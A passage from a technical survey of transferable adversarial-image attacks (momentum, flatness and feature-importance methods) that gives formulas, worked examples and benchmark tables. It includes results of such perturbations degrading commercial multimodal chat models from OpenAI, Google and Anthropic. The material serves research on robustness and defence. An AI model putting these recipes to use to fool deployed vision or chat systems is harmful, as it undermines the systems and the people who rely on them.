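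Global momentum initialisation stays closer to the original idea of steadier steps. It first takes several large steps only to build up the running total of gradients, so the first real step already follows several of them. This also improves transfer, but in the 2026 benchmark described below, it helps much less than averaging over nearby images.

### A larger perturbation within the same budget

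Dong and colleagues suggested that momentum might help because steadier steps produce larger perturbations. The budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so two perturbations within it can differ a lot in overall length. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, I-FGSM ended with changes of (12, 4), with a length of 12.6. MI-FGSM ended with (12, 12), with a length of 17.0, which is 34% longer.

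The length of a perturbation doesn't alone determine how well it transfers. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, so no permitted perturbation is longer, yet MI-FGSM beat it in all twelve of Dong and colleagues' pairings of normally trained networks. Length may be part of the reason I-FGSM does badly, but it can't explain why momentum does better than a single full-length step.

I-FGSM also falls short of the allowed perturbation size when the limit is on total length (L2) instead of on each pixel. In the L2 versions of these attacks, every step has the same length, and the steps add up to the full budget only if they all point the same way. I-FGSM's steps partly cancel.

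The choice of step size can change the ranking of the older attacks. Wu and colleagues compared FGSM with five-step I-FGSM on 30 pairings of six ImageNet networks, and I-FGSM did better in 22 of them. They used steps of 5 with a budget of 15, so a pixel whose change reverses direction once early on can still reach its limit. Usually the steps add up to exactly the budget, and every reversal leaves part of it unused. Some of the weakness that other teams found in I-FGSM may come from these smaller steps and not from overfitting. The similarity of the networks also mattered, since the eight pairings where I-FGSM did not do better were all attacks from VGG networks on ResNets and DenseNets.

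Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, measured how much various attacks disturb images at the same budget of 8. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the activations that two sets of images produce in an Inception network. The FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 40.5 for variance tuning and 56.4 for PGN, one of the flatness attacks described below. Attacks that transferred better tended to disturb the images more.

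However, a high FID may be a result of good transfer rather than its cause, because a perturbation that transfers well to Inception networks will probably also change their activations. A higher FID also doesn't always come with better transfer. RAP, another flatness attack, had a higher FID than PGN (68.0), but it fooled Inception-v3 on 50.3% of images, compared with 59.5% for PGN. A cleaner test would scale I-FGSM's final perturbation to the length of MI-FGSM's and measure how much of the gap in transfer disappears.

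### Flatter peaks

Another explanation is that where the attack ends affects transfer. Differences between the networks matter less if it ends at a flat peak of the surrogate's loss, provided that the target network has a similar peak nearby. Suppose that the surrogate's loss has two peaks. The first reaches 10 but falls by 3 for every unit of distance from the top, while the second reaches only 8 but falls by 0.5. An attack that maximizes only the surrogate's loss would choose the first. If the target network's loss has the same shape but is shifted two units to one side, the image at the first peak has a loss of 4 on the target, while the image at the second has a loss of 7.

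Qin and colleagues built this idea into an attack called RAP in 2022. At each step, the attack searches the neighbourhood of the current image for the small change that lowers the loss most, then moves the image to raise the loss at that worst point. The loss there can be high only if it is high throughout the neighbourhood.

PGN, which Ge and colleagues introduced in 2023, penalises steep slopes instead. It tries to maximise

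J(x, y) − λ · ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. PGN estimates them by comparing two ordinary gradients, one at x and one at a point x* slightly downhill:

x* = x − r · ∇ₓJ(x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖

gradient of the penalty ≈ λ · (∇ₓJ(x, y) − ∇ₓJ(x*, y)) / r

Here r is the distance to x*. Subtracting the penalty's gradient from ∇ₓJ(x, y) and writing δ_PGN for λ/r gives

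(1 − δ_PGN) · ∇ₓJ(x, y) + δ_PGN · ∇ₓJ(x*, y)

The attack computes this at random points near the current image, averages the results, and adds the average to MI-FGSM's running total. Zhang and colleagues ran it with 20 random points per step and δ_PGN = 0.5. At that value of δ_PGN, the penalty on steep slopes becomes a plain average of gradients at pairs of nearby points, so the flatness method is very close to the averaging that Wu and colleagues had proposed five years earlier.

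Niu and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much PGN's penalty for steepness contributes. Averaged over the eight networks other than the surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded 28.6% of the time. Adding up gradients at 20 random nearby images, without the penalty, raised this to 63.7%, and PGN reached 73.8%. About 35 of the 45 points separating PGN from MI-FGSM can therefore be gained without the penalty. The remaining 10 points may not all come from flatness, because PGN computes two gradients at each nearby image.

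The height of the loss peak also matters. Niu and colleagues plotted the loss around their perturbed images and found that PGN reached flatter but lower peaks than random sampling. Their attack takes its samples uphill, in the direction of the latest gradient. It reached a higher loss while keeping the surface flat, and transferred better than PGN.

PGN and the attack by Niu and colleagues also outperformed MI-FGSM on commercial chat models that accept images. Niu and colleagues computed perturbations on three surrogates and tested them on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the models classified 79.2% of clean pictures correctly. MI-FGSM lowered this to 74.7%, PGN to 56.8%, and Niu and colleagues' attack to 47.5%. In targeted transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, their attack produced the chosen label for 28.6% of images, compared with 4.7% for PGN and 0.2% for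 MI-FGSM.

### A theory of flatness across surrogates

The case for flatness rests mostly on experiments and on an analogy with training, where networks that settle in flat regions of the loss often do better on new data. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to give this case a mathematical basis in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. Two of them also helped develop RAP.

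They treat the surrogates as random draws from one population of networks and the possible targets as draws from another. R stands for an attack's expected failure, so lower is better. Their theorem states that, with high probability,

R(targets) ≤ R(surrogates used) + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term

Sharpness is the most that any small further change to the image can increase failure on the surrogates. D measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to perturbed images that succeed on the surrogates. The constants c₁ and c₂ trade these terms off against each other. Here r is an upper limit on failure across the surrogate population. The confidence term accounts for the attacker having only K surrogates.

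The first two terms add up to the worst failure in the neighbourhood, which RAP is designed to reduce. In the theorem, flatness therefore matters only through its effect on this sum. A flat region where the attack fails everywhere still gives a bad bound, which is consistent with Niu and colleagues' finding that height and flatness both matter.

The theorem is of limited use for the experiments in this field. The confidence term has K − 1 in its denominator, so with one surrogate, the usual case in these tests, it is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. D depends on the target networks, which the attacker can't examine. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on failure, it doesn't show that perturbations at sharp peaks must transfer badly.

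Zheng and colleagues concluded that attackers should seek flat peaks on several surrogates with different weaknesses. They report that flatness and diversity each contributed to transfer in their tests. This fits the older finding that extra surrogates and momentum each help, even when used together.

### Deceptive flatness

Zhang and colleagues use "deceptive flatness" to describe a place where the loss is flat around the image but very steep a short distance away. They distinguish between two measures of flatness in a neighbourhood around the image. The first, which they associate with RAP, is the largest change in loss within the neighbourhood. The second, which they associate with PGN, is the steepest gradient within the neighbourhood multiplied by the neighbourhood's radius. In their account, an attack that relies on the first measure can get stuck if its neighbourhood is too small,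 while one that relies on the second can settle in a deceptively flat spot.

Their remedy was to penalise a weighted sum of both measures. Each step uses a gradient g₀ at a random point near the image and three more gradients, g₁, g₂ and g₃, at points slightly further on. The formula they derived was

g₀ + λ · (β · (g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β) · (g₃ − g₂))

By itself, this attack transferred poorly, and the combined gradient could change sign after the seventh step. Zhang and colleagues then added g₁ + g₂ + g₃ to the formula, which greatly improved the results. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the final attack fooled Inception-v4 on 95.2% of images, compared with 90.5% for PGN and 80.6% for RAP. On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, the rates were 50.9%, 46.2% and 8.3%, respectively.

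Their settings suggest that the flatness penalty had little to do with this. They set β to 0.5 and λ to half the step size, which is about 0.003 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The four gradients then have weights of 0.998, 1.002, 0.998 and 1.002, so the attack is almost a plain sum of them. It does this at 20 random points per step, computing 80 gradients, twice as many as PGN. The results are strong evidence that averaging over more nearby points helps, but weak evidence that deceptive flatness was the problem.

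*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of flatness attacks. These attacks usually look for the worst neighbour by following the current gradient downhill, which can lead them to one unusually sharp spot. Flattening that spot may do little for the rest of the region. Peng and colleagues subtract a running average of past gradients from the current one and probe in the direction that remains. This raised average success rates across eight networks by 1.0 point over PGN with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, by 0.4 with ResNet-50 and by 0.3 with DenseNet-121. These small gains suggest that if flatness attacks do tend to probe the wrong neighbour, it lowers their success rates only slightly.

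### Signs, convergence and adaptive steps

Whatever direction they compute, most of these attacks then discard everything but its signs. Tao, Long and colleagues argued in December 2025 that this undermines the optimisation. The sign of a number is the number divided by its own absolute value, so for each pixel value

sign(g) = g / √(g²)

A sign attack is an adaptive method with no memory. It sets each pixel value's step size from the current gradient alone, so a tiny gradient and a huge one produce steps of the same size. It can therefore keep overshooting a peak and fail to converge, even when the loss has a simple shape with a single peak.

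Their alternative, AdaMI, keeps MI-FGSM's running total g but divides it by a longer record of its size:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + c) )

The formulas apply to each pixel value separately. The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. The step size αₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. If β is 0 and c is negligible, the fraction is the sign of g, so the direction is the same as in MI-FGSM.

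Suppose one pixel value has running totals of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 in four successive steps. In the fourth step, a sign attack moves it by the full α. An adaptive attack that weights the squares of the four totals equally divides 0.1 by their root mean square, √0.7525 or about 0.87, and moves the pixel value by only 12% of α.

Tao and colleagues proved that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave (curves downwards everywhere). The proof covers the average of all the images produced along the way, but an attacker would normally use the last one. They consider concavity a reasonable assumption because the permitted changes are so small. But a concave loss has no poor local peaks, and escaping those is the usual reason for adding momentum, so the theorem does not address the difficulty behind the overfitting explanation.

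In the AdaMI paper's tests, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 and ten steps, AdaMI raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception-v3 from 36.8% to 38.4%, and on MobileNet-v2 from 45.8% to 49.2%. Applying the same idea to PGN raised its success on Inception-v3 from 59.5% to 59.9%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised success on Inception-v3 from 20.6% to 36.8%, so using signs seems to lower success much less than omitting momentum did.

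Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, had already noticed that taking the sign cancels most of the benefit of adaptive methods. Adam divides the running average of each pixel value's gradient by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged, so an attack that applies Adam and then takes the sign moves in the same direction as ordinary momentum. Yin and colleagues left out the sign, scaled each step to an overall length that shrinks at each iteration, and clipped the result to the budget. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, their attack fooled Inception-v4 on 60.7% of images, compared with 54.3% for MI-FGSM. With the other three surrogates, the gains on normally trained networks were between 1 and 4 points.

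Momentum is also used in attacks that don't need to transfer. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD in 2020 to test a network's robustness with full access to its weights. Each update combines three quarters of a new gradient step with one quarter of the previous movement, and the program halves the step size when progress stalls. Testers therefore don't have to tune the step size by hand. Poor tuning is a common reason that attacks are too weak and make a network look more robust than it is.

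Auto-PGD's momentum does little for transfer. In Tao and colleagues' tests, Auto-PGD fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but Inception-v3 on only 20.8%, about the same as I-FGSM. Auto-PGD cuts the weight of earlier steps by three quarters at every update, whereas MI-FGSM normally keeps all past gradients at full weight. The result fits Dong and colleagues' finding that transfer is best when the decay factor is close to 1.

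### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred attacks under common conditions, including 27 that change how the attack computes or uses gradients. Their benchmark uses 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. They tested the altered pictures on four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The first section's figures for FGSM and I-FGSM also come from this benchmark.

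Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which nearly every iterative attack succeeds. Leaving it out gives a better picture of transfer:

| Attack | Published average | Average without ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 39.7% |
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 40.6% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 35.0% | 40.8% |
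| Global momentum initialisation | 44.7% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| Variance tuning | 52.7% | 48.8% | 41.9% |
| RAP | 53.6% | 49.8% | 42.9% |
| Enhanced momentum | 54.7% | 50.9% | 43.6% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 65.4% | 49.7% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% | 49.0% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 47.6% |

Momentum raised I-FGSM's average success rate on unseen networks and defences by about 11 points. Variance tuning added another 16, and PGN added 19 more. MEF, the best of the 27 attacks, is also a flatness attack. It approximates the worst points in the neighbourhood by using earlier samples to choose new ones, and reuses gradients to save time. Large gains on transformers came only with the later methods. On ViT, the success rate was 7.5% with I-FGSM, 14.5% with momentum and 68.4% with MEF.

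GRA corrects each gradient with the average gradient over nearby images and takes smaller steps for pixels whose update direction keeps changing. It has no explicit penalty for sharpness, yet it came within 3 points of PGN and did far better than RAP, which optimises directly for flatness. In this benchmark, averaging over nearby images therefore predicted success better than explicitly aiming for flatness.

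Several newer attacks did worse than older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after variance tuning, ten had lower averages than it did. One of these, AI-FGTM, which uses Adam, scored 36.3%, below plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons, in which teams tested their methods against weak baselines.

Computing time still differs between methods under the common conditions. MI-FGSM needs ten gradients per image, while PGN with 20 random points per step needs 400. Using the extra time for more steps would not help MI-FGSM, since its transfer declines with more steps, but enhanced momentum or variance tuning might improve with more samples. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses.

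I-FGSM's success rate of about 40% on the adversarially trained network is probably mostly the network's ordinary error on clean images. The benchmark counts any wrong label on a perturbed image as a success, even if the network had already mislabelled the original. The weak untargeted attacks all scored almost the same, and no untargeted attack scored below 38%. Nearly all targeted attacks, which must produce one particular label, scored close to zero.

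On that reading, momentum raises the figure from 39.7% to 40.6%, or about nine more wrong labels per 1,000 images. PGN adds about 9 percentage points to I-FGSM's figure. Momentum also makes little difference against randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the picture. I-FGSM scores 26.2% against it and MI-FGSM scores 27.4%.

Momentum had a larger effect on the adversarially trained networks in the 2017 and 2021 experiments, where it raised the attack success rate on one version of Inception-v3 from 4.6% to 13.4%. Those networks had been trained partly on single-step perturbations from other networks, which protects less than training on a strong iterative attack. The term "adversarially trained" therefore covers defences of very different strength, and momentum helps little against the stronger ones.

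### Momentum's share in other attacks

Momentum is now so common that its contribution is easy to overlook. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM is the default update for attacks that transform the image, replace the loss, modify the surrogate or combine several surrogates. A high score for one of these attacks therefore reflects both the method and momentum.

Tao and colleagues ran four image transformations with and without momentum, again with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8. TI smooths the gradient, which approximates attacking shifted copies of the picture. DI resizes and pads the picture at random, SI uses copies at several brightness scales, and Admix blends in small portions of other pictures. Averaged over seven target networks, three convolutional and four transformers or hybrids, the success rates were:

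| Transformation | With I-FGSM | With MI-FGSM | Gain from momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 19.0% | 27.3% | 8.3 points |
| SI | 21.9% | 37.4% | 15.5 points |
| DI | 25.3% | 41.9% | 16.6 points |
| Admix | 28.8% | 46.1% | 17.3 points |

MI-FGSM without any transformation reached 29.2% on the same networks, slightly more than any of the four transformations without momentum. Momentum contributes about as much as even the best transformation, Admix. Adding Admix to MI-FGSM gains 16.9 points, and adding momentum to Admix gains 17.3.

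The gains also depend on which other techniques the attack uses. TI lowered MI-FGSM's average on these normally trained networks from 29.2% to 27.3%, although TI is intended mainly for attacking defended networks. Momentum's contribution in one combination can't be assumed to hold in another, so a paper that reports only the combined attack doesn't show how much of the attack's success comes from the new part.

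## Attacks that target chosen internal features

Over-firing attacks raise activations indiscriminately, including those of filters that support the correct label. Momentum attacks such as MI-FGSM raise the loss and change activations only as a by-product. Other attacks target particular activations inside the surrogate network, raising some and lowering others. Many use MI-FGSM's momentum steps to change the pixels.

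### Imitating another image's activations

An attacker can take the desired activations from another picture. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image x_s and a guide image x_g. They pick a layer k and search for the image x that minimises

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x_g)‖²

while keeping every pixel value within ε of the source. Here φ_k(x) is the list of layer k's activations for the image x. The result should look like the source to a person but produce nearly the same activations as the guide. The formula contains no label.

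They applied the method to the second-to-last layer of CaffeNet for 100 random pairs of images, with a budget of 10. The network never gave the perturbed image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. In their distance measurements, the attack reduced the gap between source and guide to 12% of its original size in this layer, but only to 66% in the second convolutional layer. This difference would be expected if a disturbance grows from layer to layer.

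The attack also changed which units were active (above zero). Of the units in CaffeNet's fifth convolutional layer that were active for either the source image or its perturbed version, 33% were active for both, compared with 70% for a label-based attack.

However, the imitation worked equally well on an untrained version of CaffeNet with orthonormal random weights, where the gap in the second-to-last layer also fell to 12%. With ordinary random weights, it fell to 26%. An untrained network has learned nothing about images, so being able to steer activations is not evidence about what filters have learned. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values and this layer has only 4,096 activations, which gives an attacker a lot of freedom. But Sabour and colleagues found that the number of activations in a layer doesn't reliably predict how close the attack gets.

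The perturbed images fooled other networks 54% of the time on average, but those networks usually didn't give them the guide's label. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, also from 2016, describes a version of the attack that takes repeated gradient steps and stops once the activations are close enough to the guide's.

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) used momentum to move a source image's activations closer to those of a guide image. Their Activation Attack uses the targeted form of MI-FGSM but replaces the label's loss with the distance between the two images' activations. For each source image, they chose a label at random, then chose the guide with that label whose activations were furthest from the source's.

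They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with ten labels, and on ImageNet, with a budget of about 18 and ten steps. In each case, the target network was a ResNet-50:

| Surrogate and images | Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Targeted MI-FGSM | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 91.5% | 75.1% |
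| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Targeted MI-FGSM | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Targeted MI-FGSM | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Activation Attack | 80.6% | 2.6% |

Both attacks use momentum, so the differences in their results come from what they optimise. The comparison somewhat favours the Activation Attack because the table reports its results at its best layer, which Inkawhich and colleagues found by testing on the target network.

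On ImageNet, imitation produced many more wrong labels, but hardly more of the labels the attacker had chosen. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the networks share directions that lead away from the correct label, but not the overall arrangement of labels. They attribute this to the lower accuracy of ImageNet networks. The number of labels probably matters too, since a random guess would match the chosen label 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet.

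### Lowering strong channels and raising weak ones

The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, doesn't need a guide image. Two of its three developers had also worked on GD-UAP, which raises all activations. FDA divides them into two groups. At each position in a layer, it computes the mean of the clean image's activations across all channels. It treats the channels above this mean as support for the current label and lowers them, and it raises the channels below the mean. For each layer, it tries to increase

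log ‖activations that were below the mean‖₂ − log ‖activations that were above the mean‖₂

The attack sums this quantity over all layers that have a non-linearity. It uses the clean image to define the two groups and the perturbed image's activations to compute the norms.

Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a strong activation doesn't always support the label, but they call the rule a usable approximation. They also tried other thresholds, such as the median, and found that the mean across channels worked best.

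"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" argues that the fooling rate does not show how much of the original information remains after an attack. On ResNet-152, with a budget of 4, a standard iterative attack on the label's loss changed 99.5% of labels and FDA changed 97.7%. The new label after the standard attack had ranked 21st on average among the network's 1,000 guesses for the clean image, compared with 413th for FDA. The original label fell to an average rank of 380 under FDA and 247 under the standard attack.

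The difference was larger for an image-captioning program, which its developers had built on Inception-v3 and trained further for two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues computed perturbations on the original Inception-v3 and measured how well the program's captions agreed with human ones. With a budget of 8, the score fell from 103.2 to 49.2 with MI-FGSM and to 4.9 with FDA, close to the 2.8 for an image of pure noise. This is an easy test of transfer because the program contains a modified copy of the model used to compute the perturbations.

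### Pushing further in a direction that already works

A fixed rule such as FDA's may choose poor directions. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) of Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, takes its direction from an earlier attack on the same image:

1. Run an ordinary attack, such as ten steps of MI-FGSM, to get a perturbed image x′.
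2. Record the change it causes in a chosen layer, Δ′ = f(x′) − f(x), where f gives the layer's activations.
3. Start again from the clean image and search for an image x″ whose own change, Δ″ = f(x″) − f(x), has the largest possible dot product with Δ′.

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it increases with the size of a change in the right direction. Suppose the first attack changes three activations by (−1, 0, +2). Repeating that change gives a dot product of 5, and doubling it gives 10. A change of (0, +6, 0) is larger than either but gives 0.

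Huang and colleagues reason that a larger disturbance usually transfers better, but the attack can change the pixels only up to a fixed limit. The change in a middle layer can still grow a lot without a larger change to the pixels. ILA allows some deviation from the first attack's direction to make the middle-layer change larger.

On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, twenty steps of MI-FGSM reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 45.1%, while ten steps of MI-FGSM followed by ten of ILA reduced it to 37.7%. On ImageNet, ILA started from TAP, an attack that increases the change in the feature maps of all layers at once. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TAP alone reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 36.3%, and adding ILA reduced it to 15.2%. TAP already disturbs features, so much of the gain from ILA probably comes from concentrating on one well-chosen layer.

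### Weighting each activation by its importance

ILA takes its direction from another attack, which may have overfitted the surrogate. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) instead estimate how much each activation contributes to the correct label. They argue that networks share the features of the object, but each network also picks up "noisy" features of its own. An attack that disturbs all of these features uses part of its perturbation budget on ones that matter only in the surrogate.

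Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and set a random 30% of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Run each copy through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the correct label's raw score with respect to every activation in a chosen middle layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the result by its L2 norm. This gives one weight w for each activation.
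4. Define the loss L(x′) = Σ w · f(x′), which multiplies each activation of the perturbed image x′ by its weight and adds up the products.
5. Use MI-FGSM, with ten steps and a decay factor of 1, to make this loss as small as possible.

The attack lowers activations with positive weights, which raise the correct label's score, and raises activations with negative weights, which reduce that score. The masks are meant to remove fine detail but preserve the object's shape and general texture. Gradients that depend on accidental details should vary between masked copies and cancel out, while those that depend on the object should add up.

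### An example with three channels

Suppose that a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and that three channels in a middle layer respond to fur, grass and wheels. At one position, their activations are 2, 6 and 1. To keep the sums short, FIA uses only three masked copies:

| | Fur | Grass | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the clean image | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient from copy 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
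| Gradient from copy 2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Gradient from copy 3 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Sum of the gradients | 2.4 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| FIA weight (sum divided by 3) | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The L2 norm of the sums is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3. FIA's loss for the clean image is 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the attack lowers the fur activation to 1 and raises the wheel activation to 3, the loss falls to −1. The grass channel fires most strongly but doesn't affect the loss, because its gradients sum to zero.

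The same three activations have a mean of 3, so FDA would lower the grass channel and raise both fur and wheels. Raising the fur channel adds evidence for the dog. If FDA raised fur and wheels by 1 each and lowered grass by 2, the change in the dog's score predicted from the weights would be 0.8 − 0 − 0.6 = +0.2. FIA's change would lower the score by 2.

### What the importance weights add

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared FIA with other attacks at a budget of 16, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. One of these, NRDM, simply makes the activations as different as possible from those of the clean image. All three feature attacks used the same middle layer, so FDA attacked one layer here instead of every layer.

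| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 41.6% | 29.7% | 38.6% |
| NRDM | 90.2% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| FDA | 81.3% | 42.4% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 83.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% |

Disturbing features without weighting them helped on Inception-v4, whose architecture is similar to the surrogate's, but hardly at all on ResNet-152 and VGG-16. FIA roughly doubled MI-FGSM's success rate on all three target networks.

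An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gives more direct evidence. The team compared three losses: one without weights, one with weights from a single gradient of the clean image, and one with FIA's averaged weights. The averaged weights performed much better than the alternatives in every test. The success rate also rose with the number of masked copies and then levelled off. Removing 20 to 30% of the pixels worked best against normally trained networks, and about 10% worked best against adversarially trained ones. Removing half of the pixels clearly weakened the attack.

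These tests confirm that averaging matters, but they don't prove that the averaged weights identify the object. Averaging also helps attacks that aren't designed to identify important features, so FIA's weights may transfer better mainly because they contain less noise.

FIA worked best with VGG-16 as the surrogate, fooling each of the six other normally trained networks on more than 92% of images. MI-FGSM also did well with VGG-16 in the same tests, with success rates of 75 to 97%. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that smaller networks make better surrogates because they have fewer poor local optima for an attack to get stuck in. Wu and colleagues' results with VGG and DenseNet surrogates suggest the opposite, so the rule may not hold in general.

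### Momentum in the feature weights

FIA computes its weights once, from the clean image. As the attack changes the picture, the weights can become outdated. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, recompute them at every step and add them to a running total. Their attack, FMAA, therefore uses momentum twice, once for the pixel gradients, as in MI-FGSM, and once for the feature weights w:

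wₜ₊₁ = λ · wₜ + ∇_f s(xₜ) / ‖∇_f s(xₜ)‖₁

Here s is the correct label's score, and ∇_f s is its gradient with respect to the activations, averaged over 30 masked copies as in FIA. The paper's formula uses the training loss instead of s, but lowering the weighted activations makes sense only with s. After each update of the weights, the attack takes one MI-FGSM step to lower FIA's loss. It uses λ = 1.1 for the feature weights and μ = 1 for the pixels.

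In the example with the dog, the first normalised weights are (0.57, 0, −0.43) for fur, grass and wheels. Suppose that after one step the fur channel has weakened and the dog's score now depends more on the grass, so the new normalised gradient is (−0.1, 0.5, −0.4). FMAA's weights become

1.1 × (0.57, 0, −0.43) + (−0.1, 0.5, −0.4) = (0.53, 0.50, −0.87)

The attack keeps lowering the fur channel, starts to lower the grass channel, and puts more weight on raising the wheel channel. FIA would keep its original weights, so it would still not target the grass channel. An attack that used only the newest gradient would start to raise the fur channel again, undoing part of its first step.

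FMAA transferred better than FIA from all four surrogates. The table averages the success rates in He and colleagues' tests over the eight normally trained networks other than the surrogate:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | FIA | FMAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.3% | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 47.4% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 66.9% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| VGG-16 | 84.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% |

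The choice of layer could explain part of the gain with Inception-v3, because FMAA attacks an earlier layer than FIA's paper does. Both papers name the same layers for the other three surrogates, though, and the gain with Inception-ResNet-v2 is just as large as with Inception-v3.

FMAA also computes 30 gradients for its weights at each of its ten steps, or 300 in all, while FIA computes 30 once. FMAA uses different masks, removing 40% of the pixels at the first step and 10% after that. The gap between FIA and FMAA therefore combines the effects of fresh weights, more averaging, different masks and momentum.

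He and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 4 to isolate momentum's contribution, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With λ = 0, the attack recomputes its weights but keeps no memory of earlier ones. As λ grows, the earliest weights count for more, which brings the attack closer to FIA's fixed weights. At λ = 4, the first set of weights makes up about three quarters of the total. On all four networks they tested, success rose at first, peaked with λ between 1 and 1.5, and then fell. Combining new weights with earlier ones therefore works better than using only the new weights or relying mostly on the earliest ones. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it is hard to say how much memory and recomputation each contribute.

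The best values of λ are close to 1, as is the best decay factor for MI-FGSM. At λ = 1.1, the first of ten sets of weights counts 2.4 times as much as the last, so the attack still depends heavily on which features mattered in the nearly clean image.

FMAA beat FIA by an average of 6.7 percentage points on five adversarially trained networks, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. On the network that was hardest to fool, an Inception-ResNet-v2, FMAA reached 27.9%, a gain of only 1.7 points. MI-FGSM combined with two image transformations, TI and DI, reached 33.5% on that network without choosing any features.

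### The choice of layer

All these single-layer attacks depend heavily on the choice of layer. In tests with Inception-v3 and VGG-16 by Wang, Guo and colleagues, attacks on middle layers transferred best. They explain that early layers have not yet separated the classes, while late layers are too specific to the surrogate. Middle layers also worked best in tests by He and colleagues, and the best combinations of layers included middle ones.

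The Activation Attack didn't consistently follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, it worked best on deep layers of DenseNet-121 and on middle layers of VGG-19. On ImageNet, it worked better on early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 than on deep ones. The best layers to attack on CIFAR-10 separated the classes well, but the layer with the clearest separation was not always the best. No layer separated the ImageNet classes well. Inkawhich and colleagues call their analysis inconclusive.

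Huang and colleagues tested a more specific explanation for ILA. In deeper layers of the surrogate, the feature change from I-FGSM is closer in direction to the change from a perturbation computed to fool four networks at once, so I-FGSM guides ILA better there. When they used the four-network perturbation as the guide instead, results improved most at early layers, as the explanation predicts.

The attack also gets worse near the output, where the surrogate's label scores are almost a linear function of the activations. Huang and colleagues suspect that this near-linearity makes a straight push fit the surrogate's boundary better than the boundary many networks share. They added three layers near the end of a ResNet-18, with and without a non-linearity after each one, and ILA's success fell less steeply with the non-linearities. This supports their explanation, although the added layers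 also change the network in other ways.

An attacker who can't test on the target network needs another way to choose a layer. Huang and colleagues compute the ratio of ILA's disturbance to the first attack's in each layer of the surrogate, and pick the last layer where this ratio peaks. When ILA started from MI-FGSM, this rule gave the best layer for three of four surrogates and a layer within 1.3 points of the best for the fourth. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the ranking of layers hardly changed with the target network, so an attacker could also test layers on a second network of their own. FIA's developers chose the layer for their attack from a few middle layers by comparing results, which may make its published success rates somewhat too high.

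### Newer feature attacks in the 2026 benchmark

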